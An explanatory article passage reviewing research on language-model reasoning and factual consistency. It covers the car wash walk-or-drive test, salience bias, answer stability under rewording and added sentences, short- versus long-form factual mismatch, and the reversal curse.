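The data company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people with the same two options, and 71.5 per cent said "drive". Wunderlich had expected far more, and notes that GPT-5, with seven right answers out of ten, did about as well. But the two figures measure different things, because GPT-5 answered repeatedly and each person answered only once. The survey therefore can't show whether anyone would change their answer if asked again, as GPT-5 did. The participants also had little reason to think before pressing a button, and some of the 28.5 per cent who said "walk" may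 have been careless.

### Changing the distance

Li and colleagues measured how much more likely models are to give one answer than the other. They tested seven models that anyone can download, five from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. They put the word "Final:" after the question and recorded the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word. The score is the log-odds of "walk" over "drive", so a positive score means "walk" is more likely.

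With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models preferred walking in all six phrasings of the question, with average scores of 2.2 (odds of about nine to one) or more. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving on average, with a score of −2.4 (odds of about 11 to one). The results were similar when the user wanted to fill up at a petrol station or replace a flat tyre. Over all three errands, those six models preferred the right answer in only 9 of 108 prompts.

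The researchers next replaced either the distance or the goal with a blank, a vaguer version or one that favoured the opposite answer. Changing the distance moved every model towards driving. Changing the goal usually had a smaller effect, and not always in the same direction. The changes were not equally strong, because one of the new distances was 100 kilometres, while a sentence that changed the goal to buying a coffee still mentioned the car wash. Li and colleagues treat the comparison only as a rough indication.

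In their better experiment, they asked about 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for a car wash and once for a coffee shop. For coffee, a sensible score starts above zero, falls as the distance grows and drops below zero where driving becomes worthwhile. For the car wash, the car has to get there however near the place is, so if this hidden requirement decided the answer, the score would be below zero at every distance.

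The two curves had nearly the same shape in every model, but the car wash curve was lower by an average of 2.0 to 10.1, depending on the model.

| Model | Coffee at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Coffee: prefers driving from | Car wash: prefers driving from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
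| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

The first and last rows show that a large drop in a model's score doesn't necessarily change its answer. At 10 metres, changing the destination from a coffee shop to a car wash lowers Qwen3-4B's score by 13.9, which multiplies the odds of driving by about a million. The model still prefers walking by about 360,000 to one, because its preference for walking short distances was so strong to begin with. The same change lowers GPT-OSS-120B's score by only 3.0, but this is enough to switch its answer to driving, which is correct, because it hardly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

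The lower curve may not reflect the requirement. The word "car" may make "drive" more likely, whatever the user wants to do. Changing only the goal has a small and irregular effect, which gives some support to this explanation.

The scores also reflect a model's first inclination, before it has written any reasoning, and they predict its ordinary answers poorly. GPT-OSS-120B was right once in ten reruns of Opper's test. When Li and colleagues tested free-text answers to questions where some object has to be at the destination, GPT-OSS-120B was right 32 per cent of the time and Qwen3.5-27B, whose scores had favoured walking to the car wash, was right 78 per cent of the time. GPT-OSS-20B's scores favour walking 100 kilometres for a coffee, which is unlikely to be the answer it would give after reasoning.

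Models sometimes follow a hidden requirement even when an obvious cue points the other way. When the cue was a low price and the requirement was that the shop could do the job, five of six models chose the right shop at every price tested. The same contrast appeared in the free-text test. Across 14 models, answers were right 61.5 per cent of the time when an object had to be at the destination, but between 82 and 93 per cent of the time with other kinds of requirement, such as opening hours.

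### When walking is the right answer

Always answering "drive" is enough to pass the car wash test, so Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement and reverses the right answer. In one pair, the edit only replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Human raters checked both versions of every question, and ten models answered them in July 2026.

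| | Acts on the requirement when it applies | Acts on it when it doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

All ten models made the second mistake more often than the first. A test made up only of questions like the car wash one would give Claude Opus 4.6 a perfect score and miss the 18 per cent. (The human figures are somewhat flattering, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the questions.)

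Some models still failed at the original kind of problem. On the 16 pairs in which an object has to be at the destination, the answers from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always met that requirement when it applied, but GPT-5.4's did so only 47 per cent of the time. When the question was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on the car, the answer was "drive" only 46 per cent of the time on average across the models.

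The car wash question is not among the 100 pairs. Li and colleagues considered it, but it failed their checks with human raters, even after a rewrite. They required at least four of five raters to agree on each version and set minimum scores for confidence and natural wording. They don't say which check it failed, so the problem may have been with the paired version, in which the user is going to buy a gift card.

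### Writing down the goal first

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested which additions to the system prompt would correct the answer. Jo noticed that InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews, said "drive" when ordinary chatbots said "walk". The program's prompt makes the model use four headings common in interview preparation: Situation, Task, Action and Result. The model therefore has to state what the user wants to achieve before it recommends anything.

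| Model | What the system prompt contained | "Drive" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | nothing | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | role of an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | role and four headings | 17 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | role and facts about the user and the car | 6 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | role, headings and facts | 19 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | all of these and some further background | 20 of 20 |
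| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | role and four headings | 20 of 20, then 100 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | headings within InterviewMate's full prompt | 0 of 20 and 6 of 20 |

The headings gave the model no new information, yet they made far more difference than the facts about the car. In all 17 successes, the model had described the task as doing something with the car, such as getting it to the car wash. In the three failures, it had made the person the subject. The model then made its recommendation with those words in its context. Jo also credits the later additions with gains of 10 and 5 percentage points, but these are differences of two trials and one trial, which could easily be chance.

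The last two rows come from *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026). By then InterviewMate's prompt had grown to more than 60 lines. It still contained the four headings, but now among rules about style, length and the exact use of numbers. The two rows show results for different job candidates, whose details the program had inserted into the prompt.

According to Jo, instructions such as "Lead with specifics" made the model answer before it reasoned. In one reply, it began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the headings, stated that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving. This is consistent with what happens when a reply about mammoths begins with "Yes".

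However, this reply came from a separate manual test and seems unusual. In the condition with no successes, none of the 20 replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, even after giving the answer. The full prompt also asked for only 30 to 60 words and told the model to play a candidate in a job interview, and either instruction could have cut the reasoning short. Testing the instructions one at a time would show which matter. The second study also has no run of Sonnet 4.6 without a system prompt, so we can't tell how much the headings contributed to the 100 successes.

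Neither study included a question where "walk" was the right answer, so the headings may partly have made the model more likely to say "drive". Li and colleagues tried a similar instruction, to break the goal into steps or resources, on four other models and scored both halves of each pair. It raised one model's score by about 4 percentage points and did not reliably improve the other three.

### Does it matter that the question doesn't say where the car is?

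A common defence of the chatbots is that the question doesn't say where the car is, and walking would be right if the car were already at the car wash. In response, *The Car Wash Test*, a Substack post, uses the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation to argue that a listener should assume the ordinary situation unless told otherwise. Here, that means the user is with the car and the car can be driven.

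The question also points to this reading. Someone who asks whether to drive normally has a car with them, and the only car mentioned is the dirty one. The distance curves also don't look like those of models that place the car at the car wash. If the car were already there, the user would need a second car to drive there at any distance, yet all six models that preferred walking at 100 metres switched to driving by 3 kilometres.

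Jo's experiment tests the defence more directly. One system prompt stated that the user was at home and that her Honda Civic was parked in the driveway. With this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "drive" in 6 of 20 trials, compared with none when the prompt gave only the role. The difference is probably not due to chance, so the missing location may explain some of the failures. But the model still recommended walking in the other 14 trials, even with the location in its context.

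Giving the car's location might help more in the question itself than among other details in a system prompt. Some forum users reported that models which had said "walk" changed to "drive" when the question mentioned that the car was at home or in the driveway, though these were mostly single tries. Stating the hidden requirement seems more dependable than stating the location. When Li and colleagues added a clause to their questions that stated the requirement, all ten models chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time, while an irrelevant clause of similar length changed almost nothing.

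The models' explanations seldom suggest that they were mistaken about where the car was. Jo estimates that about 70 per cent of the wrong answers gave only the distance as a reason, and another 20 per cent added reasons such as saving fuel. In the remaining 10 per cent, the model acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar in Opper's test, suggesting walking there and then driving the car through the wash.

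### Salience bias

The distance is the most prominent detail in the question, and for almost any other errand it would decide the answer. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) use the term "salience bias" for the tendency to answer from such a cue while overlooking what the task requires. Li and colleagues found a sign of this bias when they varied the strength of the cue in 19 scenarios. Accuracy rose from 70 per cent with a strong cue to 76 per cent with a medium one and 84 per cent with a weak one.

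Wu, Xue and colleagues wrote 1,145 requests that can't be carried out, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request includes numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. A model passed only if it pointed out that the request couldn't be carried out and did not then supply a plan or a result. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, passing 54.8 per cent of the time, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5 per cent. Eight models passed less than 30 per cent of the time.

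These rates don't measure how often chatbots fail in ordinary use, because the researchers selected requests that a strong model had got wrong. But within the test, the models avoided the trap less often as the count of irrelevant numbers in a request rose, and this held for all four types of request.

The researchers also tested whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge. They took replies in which a model had mentioned the problem but complied anyway, and asked four models about the same facts without the original task. The models answered correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, which is good evidence that a model can have the relevant knowledge and not act on it. But the test covered only cases where the model had already shown that knowledge, so it provides little evidence about replies that never mentioned the problem. Those replies made up between 29 and 60 per cent of each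 model's total.

A short instruction to check first whether a task is feasible considerably raised the pass rate in the two models tested. As with Jo's headings, it would be useful to know whether it also made the models object to tasks that were possible. Li and colleagues found a similar problem with one of their prompts, which told models to imagine that the most prominent object or place was unavailable. With that prompt, DeepSeek R1 applied requirements where they didn't belong 31 percentage points more often.

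### How newer models answer

Opper has since repeated the question in polls where each model answers once. One of these, *I want to wash my car*, polled 50 models, and 36 of the 49 that answered chose "walk". Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 pro and Qwen3.7-Max chose "drive" because the car has to be there. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which had answered correctly in all ten reruns in February, now chose "walk".

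Three of the 13 votes for driving were based on the argument that driving is quicker or more convenient, which has nothing to do with washing the car. GPT-5.4 pro and a small Qwen model gave this argument in almost the same words. That is odd for models from different companies, and it raises some doubt about whether the site recorded every reply under the right name.

Smaller polls varied the wording slightly. In the table, a dash means the model did not take part or its vote is unknown.

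| Wording | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I want to wash my car", 50 metres (50 models) | walk | – | drive |
| The same question (4 models) | drive | walk | – |
| "I need to wash my car", 50 metres | drive | drive | – |
| 50 metres "away from my home" | walk | drive | – |
| 20 metres | drive | – | walk |

GPT-5.5 gave opposite answers in two Opper polls with the same question, so a model's answer can change between runs even when the wording doesn't. A single vote therefore can't show whether "need" helped Claude Fable 5 or the shorter distance misled Claude Opus 4.7. In another poll, Opper offered the option "Take car" instead of "drive", and both Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Opus 4.6 chose it. Naming the car among the options may have helped, but another reply in that poll cited earlier results of the car wash test, so at least one model had the answer in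 its context.

Results reported from chat apps are no better. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, which updates one tester's single runs of GPT, Claude, Gemini and other systems to May 2026, found that most still failed. But that tester's question was harder. According to *The Carwash Test*, it begins "My car is dirty" and never says that the user wants to wash the car.

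## The same question reworded: how often the answer changes

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), Elazar, Kassner and colleagues tested early language models such as BERT on 38 kinds of fact, using 328 sentence patterns. The models' answers were generally inconsistent across rewordings. Researchers have since measured consistency in chatbots using hundreds of ordinary questions.

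*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on four benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and GSM8K and MATH-500 consist of mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased the questions, for example by reordering clauses or making a question more polite. The researchers discarded paraphrases that were too close to the original wording or that failed either of two automatic checks for equal meaning. The tested models always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling could not explain a changed answer.

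Average accuracy changed little. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 got 38.3 per cent of questions right in their original wording and 38.4 per cent when judged by its most common result across the paraphrases. But the published rates imply that about 45 of the 1,040 questions went from right to wrong or unanswered, while about 46 went the other way.

The study's headline figures come from small models. On MATH-500, the smallest model tested, Qwen3-0.6B, had the highest rate of questions where the result on the original wording differed from the most common result on the paraphrases, at 23 per cent. Small Qwen models also gave conflicting results on up to 47 per cent of paraphrase sets. For GPT-4.1, that share ranged from 8 per cent on MATH-500 to 30 per cent on SimpleQA.

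Some of these changes were to or from "not attempted", which the researchers counted as a separate result on the two factual benchmarks. Qwen3-1.7B's result changed on 22 per cent of SimpleQA questions, but it got only about 1 per cent of them right, so nearly all its changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were more consistent on average, but reasoning didn't help everywhere. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B's rate of changed results fell from 6.2 to 2.1 per cent on MATH-500 but rose from 15.0 to 20.5 per cent on SimpleQA. Reasoning may not help much with an obscure fact that the model has barely learned.

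### Right on one wording, right on all

Faghih and colleagues compare three kinds of accuracy. The usual kind counts the questions a model gets right in their original wording. The second counts those it gets right in at least one wording, and the third counts only those it gets right in every wording. Suppose someone asks four questions about the invented Carrow Head lighthouse, each in five wordings:

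| Question | Original | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the tower | right | right | right | right | right |
| Year it opened | right | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| Number of steps | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Name of the first keeper | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The model gets two of the four questions right in their original wording, so its ordinary accuracy is 50 per cent. It gets three right in at least one wording (75 per cent) and one right in all five (25 per cent). Its average over all 20 answers is 45 per cent, close to its ordinary accuracy. Neither figure shows that the model got half the questions right in some wordings and wrong in others.

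Real models show gaps of a similar size.

| Model and benchmark | Original wording | At least one wording | All wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 49.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8% | 31.0% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, TruthfulQA | 65.2% | 75.5% | 44.1% |

GPT-4.1 was right on some wordings but not others for about a quarter of the SimpleQA questions. That share depends partly on how many wordings are tested, because each extra one gives the model another chance to get a different result. A study with twenty wordings per question would find a larger share than one with five, even for the same model.

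### Does one right answer show knowledge?

Faghih and colleagues take a right answer to at least one wording as a sign that the model knows the fact but doesn't always retrieve it. They argue that lucky guesses are very unlikely, because someone guessing the capital of France would have thousands of cities to choose from.

Many factual questions are much easier to guess. One SimpleQA question asks how many television match officials at the 2019 Rugby World Cup were from England. The answer is surely a small number. A model that picked at random from four equally likely numbers would be right 25 per cent of the time on one wording. With five wordings and independent guesses, it would be right at least once 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). The tested models didn't choose at random, but when a model gives several answers similar probabilities, changing the wording can have much the same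 effect as picking again at random.

Of the SimpleQA questions that GPT-4.1 failed in their original wording, it got 20.4 per cent right in at least one paraphrase, but its most common result across the paraphrases was right for only 7.2 per cent. The second figure is the better estimate of how often the original wording happened to prevent a correct answer that the model could usually produce, because the most common result is less likely to be right by luck.

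Even when a model is unlikely to have guessed the right answer by luck, "knowledge" may be too strong a word. A model that has learned both 41 and 47 metres as the height of Carrow Head has learned the right figure, but it may have nothing that marks that figure as correct.

The researchers also tried to recover the hidden knowledge by telling models to paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it. GPT-4.1's right answers rose from 39.4 to 41.8 per cent, while its wrong answers rose by only 0.2 points, so it may have retrieved a little more of what it knew. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 per cent, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 per cent. It mostly attempted more questions, and about nine out of ten of the extra answers were wrong.

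Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, offer stronger evidence that models can fail to retrieve what they have learned. They chose 2,150 hard-to-guess facts from Wikipedia, such as the name of the club where Oasis played their first gig. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact and asked it to fill in the fact. They then asked four ordinary questions about the same fact. The model answered each question eight times and passed each one only if more than half of its answers were right, so one lucky guess was not enough.

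By this test, GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning they failed at least one of the four questions for 25 to 33 per cent of the facts. Across the models tested, reasoning let them recall 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but could not recall without it.

This supports a more cautious version of Faghih and colleagues' view, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rewording. Two of the four questions ask for the fact in reverse, such as which band first played at the club, which is harder for models. The Wikipedia passage, typically about 100 words long, may also contain clues that help a model work out an answer it hasn't firmly stored. And all the facts come from a source that developers are likely to include in the training text, so the 95 to 98 per cent wouldn't apply to facts found on only a few obscure pages.

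### Do the paraphrases mean the same?

Faghih and colleagues had people check whether the questions in about 1,250 pairs meant the same thing. These checkers agreed with the automatic checks on 92 to 98 per cent of pairs, depending on the benchmark. Even this small amount of disagreement matters for accuracy on all wordings, because one bad paraphrase can make a model fail the whole question. On GSM8K, agreement was 92.4 per cent and each question had about eight paraphrases. If the doubtful paraphrases were spread at random, about half of the questions would have at least one.

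The GSM8K results look as if a few paraphrases left out or altered a detail of the original question. All 13 models, including those that were otherwise very reliable, lost between 3 and 6.5 points of average accuracy on the paraphrases. GPT-4.1's average fell from 94.0 to 89.7 per cent, but its most common answer was still right for 93.6 per cent of the questions. A few faulty paraphrases would lower the average in this way while rarely changing the most common answer.

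When the researchers required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase as well, GPT-4.1's rate of changed results on GSM8K fell from 3.1 to 2.0 per cent, and GPT-4.1-mini's fell by half, from 2.7 to 1.4. Qwen3-0.6B's rate rose slightly, from 17.7 to 18.8. Bad paraphrases therefore seem to explain a good part of the inconsistency of the stronger models on this benchmark, but hardly any of the weak model's. (The study also gives two different figures for GPT-4.1's accuracy on all wordings of GSM8K, 70.0 and 87.2 per cent, so the comparison above uses only the factual benchmarks.)

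The study appeared in July 2026, when its 13 models were well behind the best available. *Hallucination-R1*, by Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), includes results for a somewhat newer model, GPT-5. They trained a small language model to paraphrase questions, rewarding it when a paraphrase kept the meaning but led another model to a wrong answer. They then tested various models on questions that each had answered correctly in the original wording.

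| Model | Wrong on one paraphrase | Wrong on at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4–10% | 12–26% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30–48% | 71–87% |

The ranges cover three sets of questions and two versions of the paraphrase writer. GPT-5 was much steadier than the small model, but still failed fairly often on paraphrases the writer had learned to make difficult. Ordinary users don't choose their words to cause mistakes, so failure rates in everyday use are probably lower.

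They may also be too high because some paraphrases may have changed the meaning of the question. The language model DeepSeek-V3 checked for this, but a writer rewarded for causing errors will also learn to produce altered questions that DeepSeek-V3 wrongly accepts, since those easily get a "wrong" answer. GPT-5's error rate was only 4 per cent on one set of questions, so a few such mistakes would make a large difference.

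### An irrelevant sentence before the question

Rewording a question can change its meaning. Researchers can avoid this by leaving the question as it is and changing only the text before it. Wu and colleagues, for example, added a remark about a castle to an arithmetic problem about Buckingham Palace. They call the stability of answers under such additions cross-contextual consistency. In an example from SimpleQA, the question is which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, and the added sentence is that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career, which gives no information about the answer.

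A simple version of their measure compares every answer given without an added sentence with every answer given with one, and calculates the share of pairs that match:

S = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the n answers to the plain question, y₁ to yₘ are the m answers to the question with added sentences, and k is 1 if two answers are the same and 0 if they differ. Suppose a model answers the plain Carrow Head question 30 times, giving 41 metres 18 times and 47 metres 12 times. With the added sentences, it gives 41 metres 12 times and 47 metres 18 times. Then 18 × 12 + 12 × 18 = 432 of the 900 pairs match, and S is 0.48. S would be 1 if the model always gave 41 metres, and close to 0 if it generated a new height each time.

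The score S can be low even if the added sentence changes nothing. If the model had answered 41 eighteen times and 47 twelve times both with and without the sentence, S would still have been only 0.52, because its answers already varied at random. The paper's main version of the score instead measures how far the distribution of answers shifts. Taken literally, it would give a very high score to a model that guesses at random in both conditions, since its guesses would be equally scattered in each.

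Both versions are meant to indicate whether an answer is likely to be true without checking it. The researchers compared them with three other methods on SimpleQA. The first column of results in the table gives the chance that a question the model usually gets right has a higher score than one it usually gets wrong. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. The last column gives the average gap between the score and the model's actual accuracy, so lower is better.

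| Measure, averaged over 16 models | Higher score for the question it gets right | Gap between score and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model states its own confidence | 49% | 78 points |
| Agreement between paraphrases | 77% | 41 points |
| Agreement between repeated runs | 79% | 39 points |
| Added sentence, main version | 82% | 17 points |
| Added sentence, simple version | 81% | 16 points |

Asking the models how confident they were was useless on this benchmark, because their stated confidence was usually very high whether they were right or wrong. The other methods all separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Adding a sentence did this only slightly better than asking the same question again, and it did worse for five of the 16 models, including GPT-4.1.

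The last column shows the clearer advantage. Many models repeated a wrong answer when asked the same question again, which made them look more reliable than they were. The added sentences evidently changed enough of these answers to bring the scores much closer to the models' real accuracy. Random pieces of web text worked nearly as well as sentences on the same topic.

Wu and colleagues also plotted 26 models by release date, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5, and found that newer models tended to give steadier answers on a benchmark of high-school statistics questions. They report this trend only for this benchmark, where stability was a weaker guide to whether an answer was right than on any of the others. On a cluster of its questions, models kept giving the same wrong answer with or without the added sentences, so a newer model could become steadier there by repeating the same wrong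 answer more often.

A model can also be consistently right and still be easy to mislead. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading material to the context, such as other chatbots agreeing on a wrong answer, its accuracy fell to 33.8 per cent. Unlike an irrelevant sentence, a claim about the answer isn't always unreasonable to give some weight to. But answering correctly 30 times evidently did not show that the model would keep to the fact when the context contradicted it.

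Questions about related facts were more informative. For each fact, the researchers asked about eight related facts, such as other details of the same person's career. They compared the 35 per cent of facts whose related questions the model answered best with the 35 per cent whose related questions it answered worst. The Qwen3 model had answered the main question correctly every time in both groups, but when it was given misleading contexts, its accuracy fell by 17.6 points in the first group and 28.8 points in the second.

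## One fact needed for two different tasks

Rewording a question doesn't change the task, so a chatbot could answer every wording consistently by relying on a long list of memorised facts. Using the same fact in two different tasks is harder. A system that consults one stored picture of the world should use the same fact in both, even if that fact is wrong.

Mistakes are more useful than correct answers in this test. For example, the chatbot that put Carrow Head at 47 metres named the 44-metre lighthouse at Dunmore Point as the taller. If Carrow Head is really 41 metres tall, the second answer is right, but the chatbot can't have used its own figure to reach it. If it had named Carrow Head, both answers would have been wrong but consistent. Two correct answers would reveal less, because true statements always agree, even when a model has memorised them separately.

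In *muddles about models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes an email that proposes such a test for maps. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had used probes to read the positions of cities from a model's internal activity, and their map put a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic. The email's writer asked whether the model would use these wrong positions to give the distance to a correctly placed city, and would have bet heavily that it wouldn't. The result could be hard to interpret, because the probe might have misplaced cities that the model had in the right place, or the model might use its positions but calculate the distance badly.

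In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs* (presented at a workshop on world models at the machine-learning conference ICML, 2025), Wolfram and Schein compared GPT-4o's mistakes across prompts, which requires no access to the model's internals. GPT-4o made the same mistakes when they rephrased a prompt or changed its language, but its results were often inconsistent across substantially different prompts that relied on the same information.

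The agreement between languages suggests that the mistakes don't depend on a particular string of words, since translations of a question usually share few tokens. But the answers differ between tasks, which suggests that whatever causes the mistakes in one task doesn't always affect the others. Wolfram and Schein conclude only that GPT-4o's responses "may not reflect a single universal world model". That caution seems right, because a second task may need an extra step that the model gets wrong.

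### Short answers and long ones

Stating a fact in the middle of a long answer is a different task from answering a question about only that fact. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly answers "When was Einstein born?" but gets the date wrong when it writes about Einstein's life.

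The researchers tested 16 small open models on 600 topics from Wikipedia, half of them popular and half obscure. For each topic, OpenAI's o3-mini-high wrote five short questions and one long query that asked for all five facts, and the researchers checked these by hand. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers and agreed with a human grader on 92 per cent of the short ones and 95 per cent of the long ones.

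All but the two smallest models did better on the short questions. Nearly every model got the same grade in both formats for 73 to 78 per cent of the facts. But two different wrong answers also counted as a match. When the right answer was 264 to 241 BCE, for example, "264 to 243 BCE" matched "264 to 241 AD".

The researchers also took the share of facts that a model got right in both formats and subtracted the share it got wrong in both. The result ranged from −0.01 to −0.51. If a model's grades matched on 75 per cent of facts, −0.01 means that it got about 37 per cent right in both formats, 38 per cent wrong in both and 25 per cent right in only one. At −0.51, the shares are 12, 63 and 25 per cent.

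The models also did worse on later facts in the long query. They got the first fact right 51.3 per cent of the time and the fifth only 30.1 per cent, a drop of about five percentage points per position. The researchers suggest that handling several requests at once makes recall harder. But the early questions may also have been easier. Most models got only 30 to 50 per cent of the short questions right, so 51.3 per cent is surprisingly high for any position in the long query, which is the harder format. Shuffling the five questions would separate the two explanations.

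Correct and incorrect answers also came in runs. After four correct facts in a row, accuracy on the next one was 57 per cent, compared with a starting level of 30 per cent. After three wrong ones, it was 24 per cent, compared with 45 per cent. Ul Islam and colleagues call this momentum, meaning that successes and errors reinforce themselves. This is plausible because each answer becomes part of the context for the next.

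However, the mixture of popular and obscure topics could produce similar figures without any such influence. Suppose a model gets 60 per cent of facts right on the popular half of the topics and 20 per cent on the obscure half, and its earlier answers have no effect on later ones. After four correct answers, the topic is almost certainly popular, so the next answer will be right about 60 per cent of the time. After three wrong answers, the topic is probably obscure, and the next answer will be right about 24 per cent of the time. A better test would replace a correct statement in a half-finished answer with a wrong one and check whether the model then makes more mistakes.

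The researchers also switched off parts of four small Qwen models, one part at a time, to find which ones an answer depended on. When a model got a fact right in both formats, the two answers shared about 32 per cent of the parts that either one needed. When it got the fact right in only one format, the answers shared about 27 per cent. This fits the idea that a model can retrieve a fact in different ways for different tasks, but the gap between the percentages is small, and one would expect some gap simply because one of the two answers is wrong in the second case.

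Newer models can also make elementary mistakes during a long task that they recognise when asked about them separately. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a model that claimed, while writing a proof, that statement A15 follows from "A16 or A15". It doesn't, since A16 alone might be true. Gemini 3.1 made a different elementary error in a proof, but when the researchers later asked it to judge that step, it rejected the step and rated the error 1 (trivial) on a scale from 1 to 5. They suggest that it may have confused two premises with neighbouring numbers, so it may have known the rule but misread a premise.

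### Facts learned in one direction

Sometimes the second task requires the same fact in reverse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues found in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that a model trained on "A is B" may be unable to answer "Who is B?". For example, a model could learn the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space" and still be unable to answer "Who was the first woman in space?".

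The researchers trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, so that no other text could have taught it the answers. Some sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each kind had 30 facts, and each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept the same order. The researchers then asked the model about the facts in new wordings and in both directions.

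| Order in training | Correct in the same direction | Correct in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The grading partly explains the 50 per cent figure, because it required an exact match and a description is harder to match exactly than a name.

When the researchers gave the model a description, the correct name was no more likely than a random name from the training sentences. This differs from the case of 41 and 47 metres, where the right answer was nearly as likely as the wrong one. Larger models did no better, and neither did models that had also seen other facts in both orders. Increasing the number of training documents from about 3,000 to 40,000 made no difference either.

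Berglund and colleagues then looked for the same effect in facts about real people. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named the parent 79 per cent of the time, which gave them 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave GPT-4 the parent's name and asked for the child, it succeeded 33 per cent of the time, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son.

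The celebrity test is weaker evidence than the test with invented facts because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on. The parent's name may be a poor clue, since few pages mention Mary Lee Pfeiffer. GPT-4 may also have declined to answer some questions because OpenAI had trained it to protect private individuals. But Llama models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

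### Why next-token training can store a fact one way

Let A be "Tom Cruise", r the words "'s mother is" and B "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". Because the network predicts each token from the ones before it, the probability that it gives to the whole sentence is

p(A, r, B) = p(A) × p(r | A) × p(B | A, r)

Training on the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" raises the product of each word's probability given the words before it. The fact is in the last factor, the probability of the mother's name after "Tom Cruise's mother is". Answering "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" requires the probability of Tom Cruise's name given his mother's. That probability isn't in the product, so training on the sentence doesn't directly teach the network to answer the question.

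In principle, the network could work out the answer by going through every person it has learned about, estimating how likely each is to have a mother called Mary Lee Pfeiffer, and choosing the best match. But ordinary training doesn't make it do this search before it answers. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the training step may add information about the mother to the network's representation of Tom Cruise without adding anything about him to its representation of her. Famous facts often avoid this problem because different pages state them in different orders.

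The reversal curse mostly disappears when the fact is in the context. If a user writes "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and then asks for her son, the network can find her name in the earlier sentence and copy the other name, so it doesn't need to have stored the reversed fact. GPT-4 does this easily, so the curse can't come from an inability to understand that the relation works both ways.

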